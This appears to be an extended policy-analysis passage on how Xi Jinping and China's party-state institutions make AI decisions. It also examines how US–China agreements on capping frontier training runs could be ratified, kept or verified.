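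Local governments often respond too eagerly. The analyst Kendra Schaefer writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the Five-Year Plan that they raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether there was enough demand or electricity. (DigiChina is a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.) In the January speech, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, Xi (2026) told officials to stop local governments from blindly "following the trend" and recklessly "burning money".

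Companies respond mostly to financial incentives. Charles Sun, another contributor to the forum, points out that the finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% advantage when agencies compare bids. Local subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The AI company Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the Five-Year Plan was final, because winning large public contracts required it.

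### Victor Shih's bottleneck

Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at UC San Diego, thinks this system sends too many decisions to one man. He argued this in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Members of the Standing Committee are formally equal, and in the past they debated policy and sometimes overruled the general secretary. Under Xi, most decisions moved into commissions and similar groups.

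The most senior member has to lead such a group, so Xi leads any he belongs to. Nearly everyone else at the meetings is a vice premier, minister or governor who ranks below him. The premier might be close to him in rank, but Shih thinks even the premier wouldn't dare to disagree. Before each meeting, Xi receives a briefing book with the policy options, and his choice in effect becomes law.

Xi therefore has to understand a wide range of subjects. Shih estimates that Xi and his colleagues attend policy meetings on about 270 days a year. If Xi divided those days equally among 20 policy fields, AI would get 13 or 14 days. Shih isn't sure how well Xi understands technology, but thinks he is probably better prepared than American leaders because Chinese experts brief the top leadership so often.

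The argument doesn't fit AI perfectly. Ding, not Xi, runs the science commission, and Asia Society reports that Xi handed the internet commission to Cai Qi in 2023. Routine AI decisions may therefore never reach Xi. But Cheung thinks Xi still has the final say over the science commission, which reports to him directly or through bodies he leads. Shih adds that Xi has purged Politburo members for pursuing a slightly different agenda from his. This gives Ding and Cai a strong reason to check with him first.

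The bottleneck probably matters most when a decision involves several bodies at once. Shih was asked what would happen if the state wanted to give DeepSeek every AI chip Huawei could make, along with land and power for data centres. He thought Xi would need to create a new group or give Ding the authority. In the January speech, Xi complained about departments issuing conflicting policies and proposed stronger central leadership by the party as the remedy (Xi, 2026, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*). That may reduce the confusion, but it also gives top leaders more to decide.

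A bottleneck also limits what Xi hears. Suppose an engineer notices that an unfinished model can disable a power grid, and the warning has to pass through four officials. If each has an 80% chance of passing it on, it reaches Xi with probability 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%. Officials may well be less likely to pass it on if Xi has recently praised the company. But a warning that does reach him can lead to action very quickly, since he doesn't have to find a statute that authorizes it, as an American president would.

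Stopping an AI system may not require Xi. Shih paraphrases Ding as arguing in a speech at Davos that China can't go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are. Shih expects the party to put people in agencies and companies who can shut a system down. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has such a person or team, because every major Chinese internet company does. He infers this from how China censors the internet, and his example is a model that spreads banned religious content faster than censors can remove it. An employee who watches for forbidden content might not notice that a model had become good at hacking.

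### How little outsiders can see

Most of this account comes from job titles, official summaries and a few agencies' unguarded disclosures. The party never announced the science commission's first meeting. Cheung found in a report by Beijing's city science committee that the commission had held three full meetings by the start of 2024. Ding's role as director became public only in June 2024, more than a year after the party created the commission. The identities of almost all the other members are still secret.

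Even specialists disagree about who heads the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The Asia Society says Cai Qi has led it since 2023, but in 2025 Shih still named Xi Jinping as its head.

Shih's claim that nobody argues with Xi is also an inference, based on the members' ranks and past purges. It is plausible, but a commission's public records would look the same whether its members argued for hours before Xi made up his mind or approved his first idea within minutes.

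### What Xi has said about AI

Xi led his first Politburo study session on AI in October 2018. He called AI a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition and urged scientists to explore its frontiers, according to the official report in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). He spoke about risk only briefly, asking officials to make AI "secure, reliable, and controllable".

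The Politburo held its second study session on AI in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention. Xi still wanted China to "win superiority" in AI, and he emphasised domestic chips and practical applications. But he also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies (Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025)).

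Experts interpreted this differently in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought Chinese advocates of AI safety were gaining influence. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the research group Concordia AI thought Xi had amplified an existing policy without changing it, and noted that he hadn't named any concrete dangers.

The Politburo study session in January 2026 was about "future industries" such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion and robots. On risks, the official report, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, included only Xi's request that officials "guard against related risks". In the full speech, which *Qiushi* published four months later, Xi listed technology going out of control among those risks, along with ethical violations and the misuse of data. He was talking about new technologies in general.

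In a speech to scientists on July 8, Xi called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described as an escalation. Nine days later he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to the official English version of his speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he asked "How to get along with thinking machines?", said he wanted AI to remain "always under human control", and called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

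Xi didn't explain what he meant by loss of control or suggest slowing down. He said China was making sure that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability", and he repeated his call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Repeating the call doesn't prove that China had failed to build the systems he requested in 2025, since he was addressing foreign governments as well as Chinese officials.

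Xi's meaning and motives are a matter of interpretation. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that it was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. She thinks he probably meant AI systems misbehaving, but says it isn't clear that he shares Western researchers' worry about AI with the wrong goals. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's main theory journal had used a broader idea of human control that included preserving human judgement. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group connects the new tone to China's progress, because dangerous models seemed a distant problem when Chinese companies were far behind. She leaves open whether the change is sincere or opportunistic. Xi was also launching an international AI organisation at the conference, so he had a diplomatic reason to sound responsible.

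Other Chinese leaders are partly concerned with keeping the party in control. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). Chen was worried about hostile uses of AI, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Chinese authorities are also wary of American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. In November Xi again called for cooperation on AI safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

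### Is China trying to build AGI?

Observers disagree about whether China's leadership is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or mainly wants to use AI throughout the economy. The answer affects how Beijing would react to an American pause or a dangerous training run. A government that expected AGI to decide its competition with the United States would find it much harder to stop developing it.

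The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that AGI is a top priority for China's leadership. The 2017 national AI plan included research on general AI, and Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed an institute for it in 2020. Several provinces followed with their own programmes, and Shanghai started one in April 2025, the same month as Xi's second study session. In Jamestown's view, the industry ministry's June meeting and the AI+ plan then made AGI part of national industrial policy. Jamestown sees no conflict between pursuing AGI and applying AI widely, because useful products pay for research and give the party legitimacy.

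Several DigiChina contributors read the same events differently. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Beijing believed it could win through AI adoption, and pointed out that it hadn't put key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that the report on the April 2025 session didn't mention AGI or even large language models, and that the lecturer was an older specialist in computer vision. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society gave a reading closer to Jamestown's. He summed up the mood as "game on for AI supremacy" and thought Xi saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat.

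Part of the disagreement is about translation. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, explains that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". Jamestown's evidence includes a competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of "general" AI, which attracted more than 120 companies. Many of them may have been selling business software built on chatbots. The Beijing institute is better evidence, since its task is to build agents with humans' core cognitive abilities.

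The Five-Year Plan, which came out after Jamestown's article, favours applying AI widely. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the previous plan. But the new plan only encourages "exploration" of paths towards general-purpose AI, and the government's annual work report for 2026 didn't mention AGI. The plan does propose exploring very large computing clusters, which would help a company train a frontier model.

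Government spending could support either AGI or the wide application of AI. In March 2025 the planning commission announced a fund of 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion), and the government promised more money for AI in robots on the same day, The Wire China reported. Loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Neither figure shows how much went to general models. The subsidies and purchasing preferences are easier to interpret, because they reward companies for using Chinese chips, whatever the chips are used for. Self-reliance may therefore be a firmer priority than either goal.

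Regulation is weaker evidence of whether Beijing wants to reach AGI quickly or to put cheap AI in every factory. Lu describes Beijing as concentrating on the safety of applications and making only modest demands on the underlying models, and a government with either aim would do that. DeepSeek's founder openly says he wants to build AGI, and the state lets him try. Schaefer expects more testing of models' abilities before release, but that would also fit either aim.

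The public evidence suggests that AGI is an approved research goal but not the centre of the strategy. Jamestown is right that the two aims can support each other, but this makes its claim hard to test, since almost any AI spending could count as a step towards AGI. Stronger evidence would be Beijing taking scarce chips from other users and giving them to one laboratory.

Outsiders might not notice if that happened. The science minister said in 2024 that the Central Science and Technology Commission had approved several major national projects. When Cheung wrote in late 2025, the government had announced only one, which was about minerals deep underground.

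## What limits Xi Jinping's choices

As far as outsiders know, no legislature, court or party body has overruled Xi Jinping since he became general secretary in 2012. But local officials carry out some of his instructions only on paper, and in December 2022 he abandoned a pandemic policy he had defended for almost three years.

### The legislature and the courts

The National People's Congress (NPC) is formally the highest body in the Chinese state. It can amend the constitution, and it elects the president and can remove him. But its nearly 3,000 deputies meet only once a year and have never voted down a government bill. The best-known dissent came in 1992, when about a third opposed the Three Gorges Dam or abstained, but the government still built it.

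The NPC's Standing Committee, which has about 170 members and meets every couple of months, can occasionally delay legislation. In 1999 a change to the highway law fell one vote short, and the committee passed it six months later. More typically, on one day in November 2026, it ratified the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi had promoted in July, and removed the industry minister, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The committee's legislative plan for 2026 commits it to following the party's leadership at every stage of lawmaking.

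The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress also reviews regulations for conflicts with national law. Provinces and cities wrote 1,976 of the 2,309 documents it received for review in 2025, according to its Legislative Affairs Commission's annual review report. A city might therefore have to change an unlawful AI rule. This system does not cover Party decisions, and ministries send their rules, including those on chatbots, to the cabinet for review.

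Chinese courts can hear a company's lawsuit against a regulator, but they can't strike down a law or review a decision by the party leadership, which also controls judges' careers. Large companies seldom sue regulators. When regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021, the company accepted the penalty and publicly thanked them. Courts have more influence over disputes between private parties. The top court plans to refine its rules on AI and data ownership over the next five years, according to Xinhua's *China to Refine AI-related Legal Framework* (2026).

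### Party rules and term limits

Xi's power comes from the party, whose rules limit him on paper. The party's constitution requires collective leadership and forbids personality cults. The Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, elects the general secretary and could in theory choose somebody else.

Deng Xiaoping and other party elders forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, but Xi has no elder of comparable standing above him. In October 2026, the Central Committee unanimously approved the report Xi presented on the Politburo's work, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026).

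The state constitution used to limit presidents to two consecutive terms. In March 2018 the NPC removed the limit by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi could have kept most of his power without this change, because the posts of general secretary and military commission chairman never had term limits. But removing the limit showed potential rivals that he planned to stay. Under an unwritten rule, leaders aged 68 or over were also expected to retire at a party congress. Xi was 69 at the 2022 congress and stayed.

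### Rivals and the military purges

The October meeting confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the party, including a former Politburo member. *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reported the lowest attendance at such a meeting in decades. The political scientist Chen Gang told Loo that the party had expelled about a fifth of the Central Committee's full members, all of whom had reached that rank after ten years of Xi's anti-corruption campaign.

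The armed forces have lost even more people. Only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin are still active on the seven-member Central Military Commission. In CSIS's *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Taylor Fravel finds that purged or possibly purged officers account for about 52% of the 176 senior military posts.

Chen reads the expulsions as proof that the party supports Xi. An article in China Leadership Monitor uses the idea of a "dictator's dilemma", in which a leader's power and vulnerability are linked. A leader who breaks the party's norms gets his way but can no longer rely on those norms to protect him. Both readings could be right. Neither implies that anyone has a veto over AI. An officer who has watched so many colleagues disappear will probably hesitate to tell Xi that an AI weapon doesn't work.

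### Fragmented authoritarianism

*Policy Making in China* (1988), by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, examined how China decided on large energy projects. It found that ministries and provinces below the top leaders often had equal rank, so they could not give each other orders. A project moved forward only through bargaining, and anyone who lost the argument could delay it. Political scientists call this "fragmented authoritarianism". Andrew Mertha argued in 2009 that journalists, activists and disgruntled officials had joined the bargaining and changed or delayed some dam projects.

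Whether this description still fits China under Xi is disputed. Xi has moved many decisions into central commissions, and Cheung thinks science policy has almost returned to the centralised party control of the Cold War. But Cheung also notes that Mao's campaigns had to contend with a deeply fragmented bureaucracy, so Xi's centralisation may not have ended that fragmentation either.

Fragmentation seems to survive mainly in how officials carry out orders. Anthony Saich of Harvard told Loo that Xi may control the political centre but is frustrated with local officials who "often feign compliance or remain passive". Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich said this happens because officials can be punished both for making mistakes and for doing nothing, so they document everything and report the numbers their superiors want. If Xi ordered every province to inspect its AI companies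 for dangerous models, he would probably receive plenty of reports, but he would struggle to know how many inspectors had understood what they were looking at.

Financial incentives also lead local officials to depart from Beijing's wishes. They need growth, and a data centre counts towards it even if half empty. In July 2026, six months after Xi complained about copycat projects, the planning commission was still warning local officials not to rush into computing projects all at once, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. The commission expected the national computing network to attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment by 2030, which makes it hard to persuade local officials to hold back.

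These constraints limit what Xi can achieve more than what he can decide. They also don't favour caution, because officials can weaken a safety rule as easily as an order to build faster.

### Companies and chips

The state needs AI companies' expertise. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University writes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the plan would give companies a larger part in decisions about major national technology projects. The plan also gives leading firms more freedom to choose their technical approach. Murphy thinks the leadership worries that too many discoveries in state laboratories and universities never become products.

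That gives companies influence, but they can't safely use it to defy the party. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. Within two weeks the regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he also founded, two days before trading was due to start.

China's dependence on foreign chips limits Xi's choices, and he can't end it by punishing people. In 2018 a newspaper close to the science ministry listed 35 "chokepoint" technologies that other countries controlled, including semiconductors and the machines that print them. According to Cheung, Chinese media organisations found in 2023 that the list had shrunk to 14. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that advanced chipmaking is now an engineering problem, and that the state can do little more to speed up the research.

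Beijing is therefore trying to get more out of the chips it has by sending work to underused data centres and moving organisations onto shared cloud services. A state-backed think tank puts cloud use in China at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. But the shortage is partly Xi's own choice, because his government has blocked most H200 purchases.

### How the 2023 generative AI rules became softer

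In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI and asked for comments. It issued the final version in July, and the rules took effect on August 15. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) describes the draft as "significantly" revised, and a comparison of the clauses confirms this.

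| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public in China can't use the service |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee its accuracy | Providers must take effective measures to improve it |
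| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Retrain and report, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No separate fine |

The change to the second row matters most because no company knew how to build a language model that was always truthful. Under the draft, every chatbot in China would have become illegal as soon as it produced a false statement. The final version kept the ban on content that threatens the party's rule.

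Chinese legal scholars and industry figures had criticised the draft as unworkable. Other parts of the government probably pushed for changes too. The Cyberspace Administration wrote the draft alone, but six other bodies also signed the final rules, including the planning commission and the ministries of science and industry, which all have a stake in growth. The Politburo had also called for attention to the development of general AI on April 28, less than three weeks after the draft appeared. No public record shows whose objections led to which changes.

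This looks like fragmented authoritarianism, but the ministries and companies were bargaining with a regulator, not with Xi. There is no sign that he had a personal position on the draft, and the Politburo's statement suggests that the leadership sided with those who wanted it loosened. The case shows that experts can change a technical rule when the leader hasn't committed himself to it.

### The missing AI law

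China still had no comprehensive national AI law in November 2026, Caixin reported. The cabinet listed a draft AI law as in preparation in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans but dropped it from the 2025 plan, according to Geopolitechs (2025). In the preface to the 2026 plan, the cabinet promises to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. But it did not include an AI law among the 14 bills it intended to submit that year or the 28 further drafts it was preparing, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

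Chinese officials have repeatedly promised AI legislation. In March 2026 the head of the NPC Standing Committee said the committee would step up research on it, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). Xi called for new AI laws in his July speech, Schaefer notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. On November 3 a planning commission official again said the work would accelerate, without giving a date.

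Lawmakers have added AI to existing statutes. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, supports AI research and calls for better ethical standards and risk monitoring. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) described these provisions when the amendment was still a draft.

The delay may be deliberate. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang points out in the DigiChina forum that the Five-Year Plan endorses "trigger-based regulation", in which regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. She writes that this approach leads to sharp swings that frighten investors. Waiting for a visible problem also works badly for a danger that might appear suddenly. A comprehensive law could require testing in advance and settle which agency is in charge. It would restrain companies and ministries, though it is hard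 to see who would enforce it against Xi.

### The end of zero-COVID

Xi had committed himself to zero-COVID, a policy that began with a failure of information. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness. On January 23 the government sealed off the city, with about 11 million people inside, which few other governments could have ordered or enforced. Lockdowns, mass testing and closed borders then kept China's official death toll below 5,000 until the end of 2021.

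The Omicron variant, which spread much faster, made this approach far more expensive. Shanghai's 25 million residents spent about two months under lockdown in spring 2022. That May the Politburo Standing Committee, with Xi presiding, told officials to fight any words or actions that questioned the policy. An official who thought the policy was failing now had good reason to keep quiet. The economy grew by 3% that year, against a target of around 5.5%. The government kept the policy in place past the October congress that gave Xi his third term.

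The Chinese government loosened some of its Covid rules on November 11, 2022. On November 24, ten people died in an apartment fire in Urumqi, and many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Protests followed in several large cities, and a few demonstrators called for Xi to resign. On December 7, the government dropped most of the restrictions.

The easing had begun before the fire, so the protests did not start it. By late November officials were recording close to 40,000 infections a day, a record, and the spread of the virus may have been about to end the policy even without the protests. Local governments were also running out of money for testing. The protests probably affected the timing, and perhaps made it worse, because the government opened up at the start of winter, when only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Xiao and colleagues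 estimated in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023 that there were 1.87 million excess deaths in the next two months, with a very wide margin of error. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks.

No institution forced the reversal. The NPC didn't vote on it, no court ruled on it, and Xi kept all his posts.

### Fast action and lasting mistakes

People who think concentrated power could make AI safer can cite the Wuhan lockdown, because Xi could probably halt a training run just as abruptly. Zhang argues that China's hierarchy can also permit technology quickly, by coordinating laws, approvals and local trials when its leaders consider a sector strategic. By early 2026, robotaxis were running in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States. Zhang adds that slower democratic systems may protect liberty and public safety better.

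The year after Omicron arrived supports the opposite worry, that nobody can correct such a leader until the damage is enormous. I think the comparison is even less reassuring for AI, because the damage from zero-COVID grew over months and Xi could see it in slowing growth and street protests. If he imposed AI safety rules that were too strict, the damage would also build gradually, as Chinese companies fell behind, and he would have time to relax them. But a dangerous model may look like a success until it does harm, and if extreme harm came all at once, he would have little warning to make him change course.

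The leadership is more likely to get an early warning from unemployment. The planning commission said in July that it would respond to AI's effects on jobs and incomes, which suggests that officials are already thinking about unrest. Concern about unrest could slow the use of AI in factories and offices without slowing frontier training.

### The 2027 Party Congress

The next regular chance to change China's leadership is the 21st Party Congress, in the second half of 2027. Its 2,360 delegates will elect a new Central Committee, which will then choose the Politburo, its Standing Committee and the general secretary, the post Xi now holds. Xi has a large say in who those delegates are. He presided over the meetings that adopted the instructions for electing them, and party officials will examine the candidates' political stance, according to Xinhua's *What to know about election of delegates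 to 21st CPC National Congress* (2026).

14ymedio's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín* (2026) reports that observers widely expect a fourth term for Xi, who will be 74 and has no obvious heir. If he died or fell seriously ill in office, the party would have to settle the succession and any urgent decision about AI at the same time.

Under the old retirement rule, six of the seven members of the Standing Committee would have to leave in 2027. Only Ding Xuexiang, who heads the science commission and will be 65, could stay. Xi can ignore the rule for others as he did for himself, so Ding's age doesn't guarantee that he will keep his seat. If he stays but takes a different job, the commission will need a new director.

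## Whether international agreements can bind national leaders

An international agreement constrains only leaders whose countries have accepted it, whereas courts and elections can constrain leaders without their consent. Trump and Xi, for example, could promise each other to limit training runs, even though nobody in either country could have forced them to. Whether they kept the promise would depend partly on who else had approved it and how easily either man, or a successor, could withdraw.

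### Four kinds of American promise

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. If all hundred vote, 34 can defeat it. The House does not vote on treaties, but it can refuse to approve funding or pass laws that a treaty needs.

Instead of seeking a two-thirds vote in the Senate, a president can ask both houses to approve an agreement by ordinary majorities, like a bill. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 with an interim agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. This is usually easier, although opponents in the Senate can often insist on 60 votes to end debate.

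US presidents can make some binding international agreements without Congress. In January 1981 Jimmy Carter made one with Iran to free 52 American hostages, and the Supreme Court later upheld the main orders that carried it out. A president may not be able to cap military AI this way, because a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress to commit the country to militarily significant limits on its forces or armaments. Lawyers would probably disagree about whether an AI model is an armament.

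A political commitment is a promise between governments that isn't legally binding, and a US president can make one without anyone's consent. Barack Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, and Donald Trump abandoned it in 2018. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report significant political commitments to Congress, but Congress doesn't vote on them.

An international agreement doesn't automatically give a president power over AI companies. If Trump promised Xi that no American company would train a model above a certain size, he would still need legal authority to stop a company that refused to comply, and no statute expressly provides it. Even a treaty might not provide it, because the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts can't enforce every treaty as law, and that a president can't make a treaty enforceable alone. Congress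 would probably have to pass a law to enforce the cap.

### How China ratifies

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the state president then acts on its decision. The cabinet can approve less important agreements. The Standing Committee also decides whether to leave a treaty, so on paper Xi has to consult legislators before leaving one, which American presidents generally don't have to do.

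In practice the committee follows the party leadership. Foreign governments can therefore be fairly sure that China will ratify whatever Xi signs, but they can't count on the committee to stop him from changing his mind.

### Leaving a treaty

The US Constitution sets out how a president makes a treaty but not how the country leaves one. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would end a defence treaty with Taiwan, which either side could leave with a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed legislators' consent. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices thought judges should stay out of such a political dispute. Justice Lewis Powell thought a court could settle it, but only after Congress as a whole had challenged the president.

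Later presidents have withdrawn from treaties without Congress's approval. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, and the Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2. George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty the following June. Thirty-two members of the House sued, but a judge dismissed their case.

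The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The US Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. The Trump administration accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty in August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

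Congress has tried to make it harder for presidents to leave treaties. In 2019 it required the administration to warn it 120 days before giving notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other. The Trump administration gave notice in 2020 without the warning, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional. A law passed in 2023 forbids the president from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Justice Powell's objection that Congress hadn't taken a position wouldn't apply to a lawsuit under that law. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI treaty.

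### Putnam's two-level game

To reach an agreement, two leaders have to find terms that both can get approved at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). The leaders bargain with each other, and each also bargains with the domestic actors whose support the deal needs, such as senators or the officials who would carry it out. A country's "win-set", which resembles Tsebelis's winset, is the range of deals that its domestic actors would accept. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

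Suppose a US president and a Chinese leader are negotiating a cap on the computation used in any one training run, measured in units of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Belfield thought a run of about 200 units would be possible by 2030, so even a cap of 60 would be a serious restriction. The American side has more chips and wants a higher cap than the Chinese side does. The president would personally accept any cap of at least 20, and the Chinese side would accept any cap up to 60. If they always settle halfway between the lowest and highest caps that both sides can accept, the cap they agree on depends on whose consent the president needs.

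| Consent needed in the United States | Lowest acceptable cap | Caps both sides accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| President alone | 20 | 20 to 60 | 40 |
| Majorities in both houses | 30 | 30 to 60 | 45 |
| Two thirds of the Senate | 40 | 40 to 60 | 50 |
| Two thirds of a more hawkish Senate | 70 | None | No deal |

Sceptical senators help the president as long as the two countries' win-sets (the agreements each leader could get approved at home) still overlap. If the Chinese side proposes a cap of 35, the president can truthfully reply that the Senate would reject it. But if the senators insist on 70, they prevent any agreement, even though both leaders would have preferred a cap of 40 to no cap.

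The tactic works only if the other side believes the leader's claim. Senators speak and vote in public, so Chinese diplomats can check what a president tells them about the Senate. A Chinese negotiator who said that the military would never accept more than 45 would be less credible, since outsiders know of no Chinese institution that has overruled Xi. His strength at home may therefore weaken him slightly in negotiations. The advantage seems rare even for other leaders. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection of case studies that Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, found that leaders seldom tried to tie their own hands and usually gained little when they did.

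A US president who can't win Senate support for a treaty could still make a deal through a political commitment, but the next president could drop it. A leader who wants to keep a promise may also be unable to get the necessary support at home, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. For example, Woodrow Wilson helped negotiate the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate refused to approve it.

Leaders can also enlarge a win-set by offering the other side something it wants. China would like the United States to relax its chip controls, but Singer (2026) argues against trading chips for Chinese safety commitments in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. This trade would make a deal more acceptable to Beijing but less acceptable to Congress, which is close to banning exports of Nvidia's best chips to China.

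Trump may have more room than most presidents to make a deal with China on AI. Brundage and Werner (2025) argued in *America First Meets Safety First* that a transactional president could make a narrow deal with Beijing without first settling disputes over human rights or the international order. They also thought that export controls could only delay China's development of very powerful AI, so the United States would eventually need some understanding with China anyway.

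### What could make an AI agreement hold

Limits are easier to enforce on things inspectors can see. Belfield thinks frontier training is promising in this respect because it needs enormous buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that few companies can make. The data centre for a 200-unit run would use about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear-related goods that governments control.

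Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, though. Ho et al.'s *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, after two years a company could stay under the cap and still train a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computation. The two governments would have to keep lowering the cap and negotiate each reduction. Belfield also accepts that the plan would make much less sense if companies learned to spread training across many smaller sites.

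To check compliance with an agreement, governments can already find large data centres in satellite images, estimate how much power they use and follow some chip sales through export licences. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Belfield's proposals for finding out include a registry of advanced chips, random audits and coded challenges sent to individual chips. A chip being used for a secret training run might not reply in time. The challenges would tell inspectors whether a chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

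No system yet exists for checking whether countries comply with international agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, describes six ways to do this, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. The report concludes that many of the necessary technologies still have to be built or properly tested.

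Brundage and Werner suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American critics doubted that anyone could measure the explosions accurately enough to check compliance. After the experiment, the governments agreed on better inspections, and in 1990 the Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0. In Putnam's terms, verification enlarged the American win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. Chinese and American engineers could run a similar experiment by measuring an ordinary training run in each country.

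Verification also has to catch violations early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose a secret training run takes six months and inspectors have a 20% chance of noticing it each month. The probability that they catch it before it finishes is 1 − 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 74%. If the monthly chance is 5%, the probability falls to about 26%. The other government could respond to a violation by restarting its own training, and this threat may deter cheating if a few months' lead is worth little. But a government would find even 74% too low if it expects that whichever country reaches some level of AI first will gain a lasting advantage.

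A country could also leave an AI cap quickly, because if it keeps its data centres, it can switch them from serving customers to training. During a six-month notice period, a government could prepare everything and then start a huge training run on the day the cap ended. Belfield proposes to address this with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries that didn't submit to international checks couldn't import advanced chips. Losing those imports would threaten China less than it might seem, because Beijing has itself blocked most purchases of Nvidia's H200. It would threaten the United States even less, because Washington controls many of the export licences.

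### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Werbach calls this a signed agreement, but the two governments announced it in separate summaries of the meeting, so it looks more like a political commitment. Neither government defined human control or provided for inspections. The Biden administration had already adopted the same policy for American weapons in 2022.

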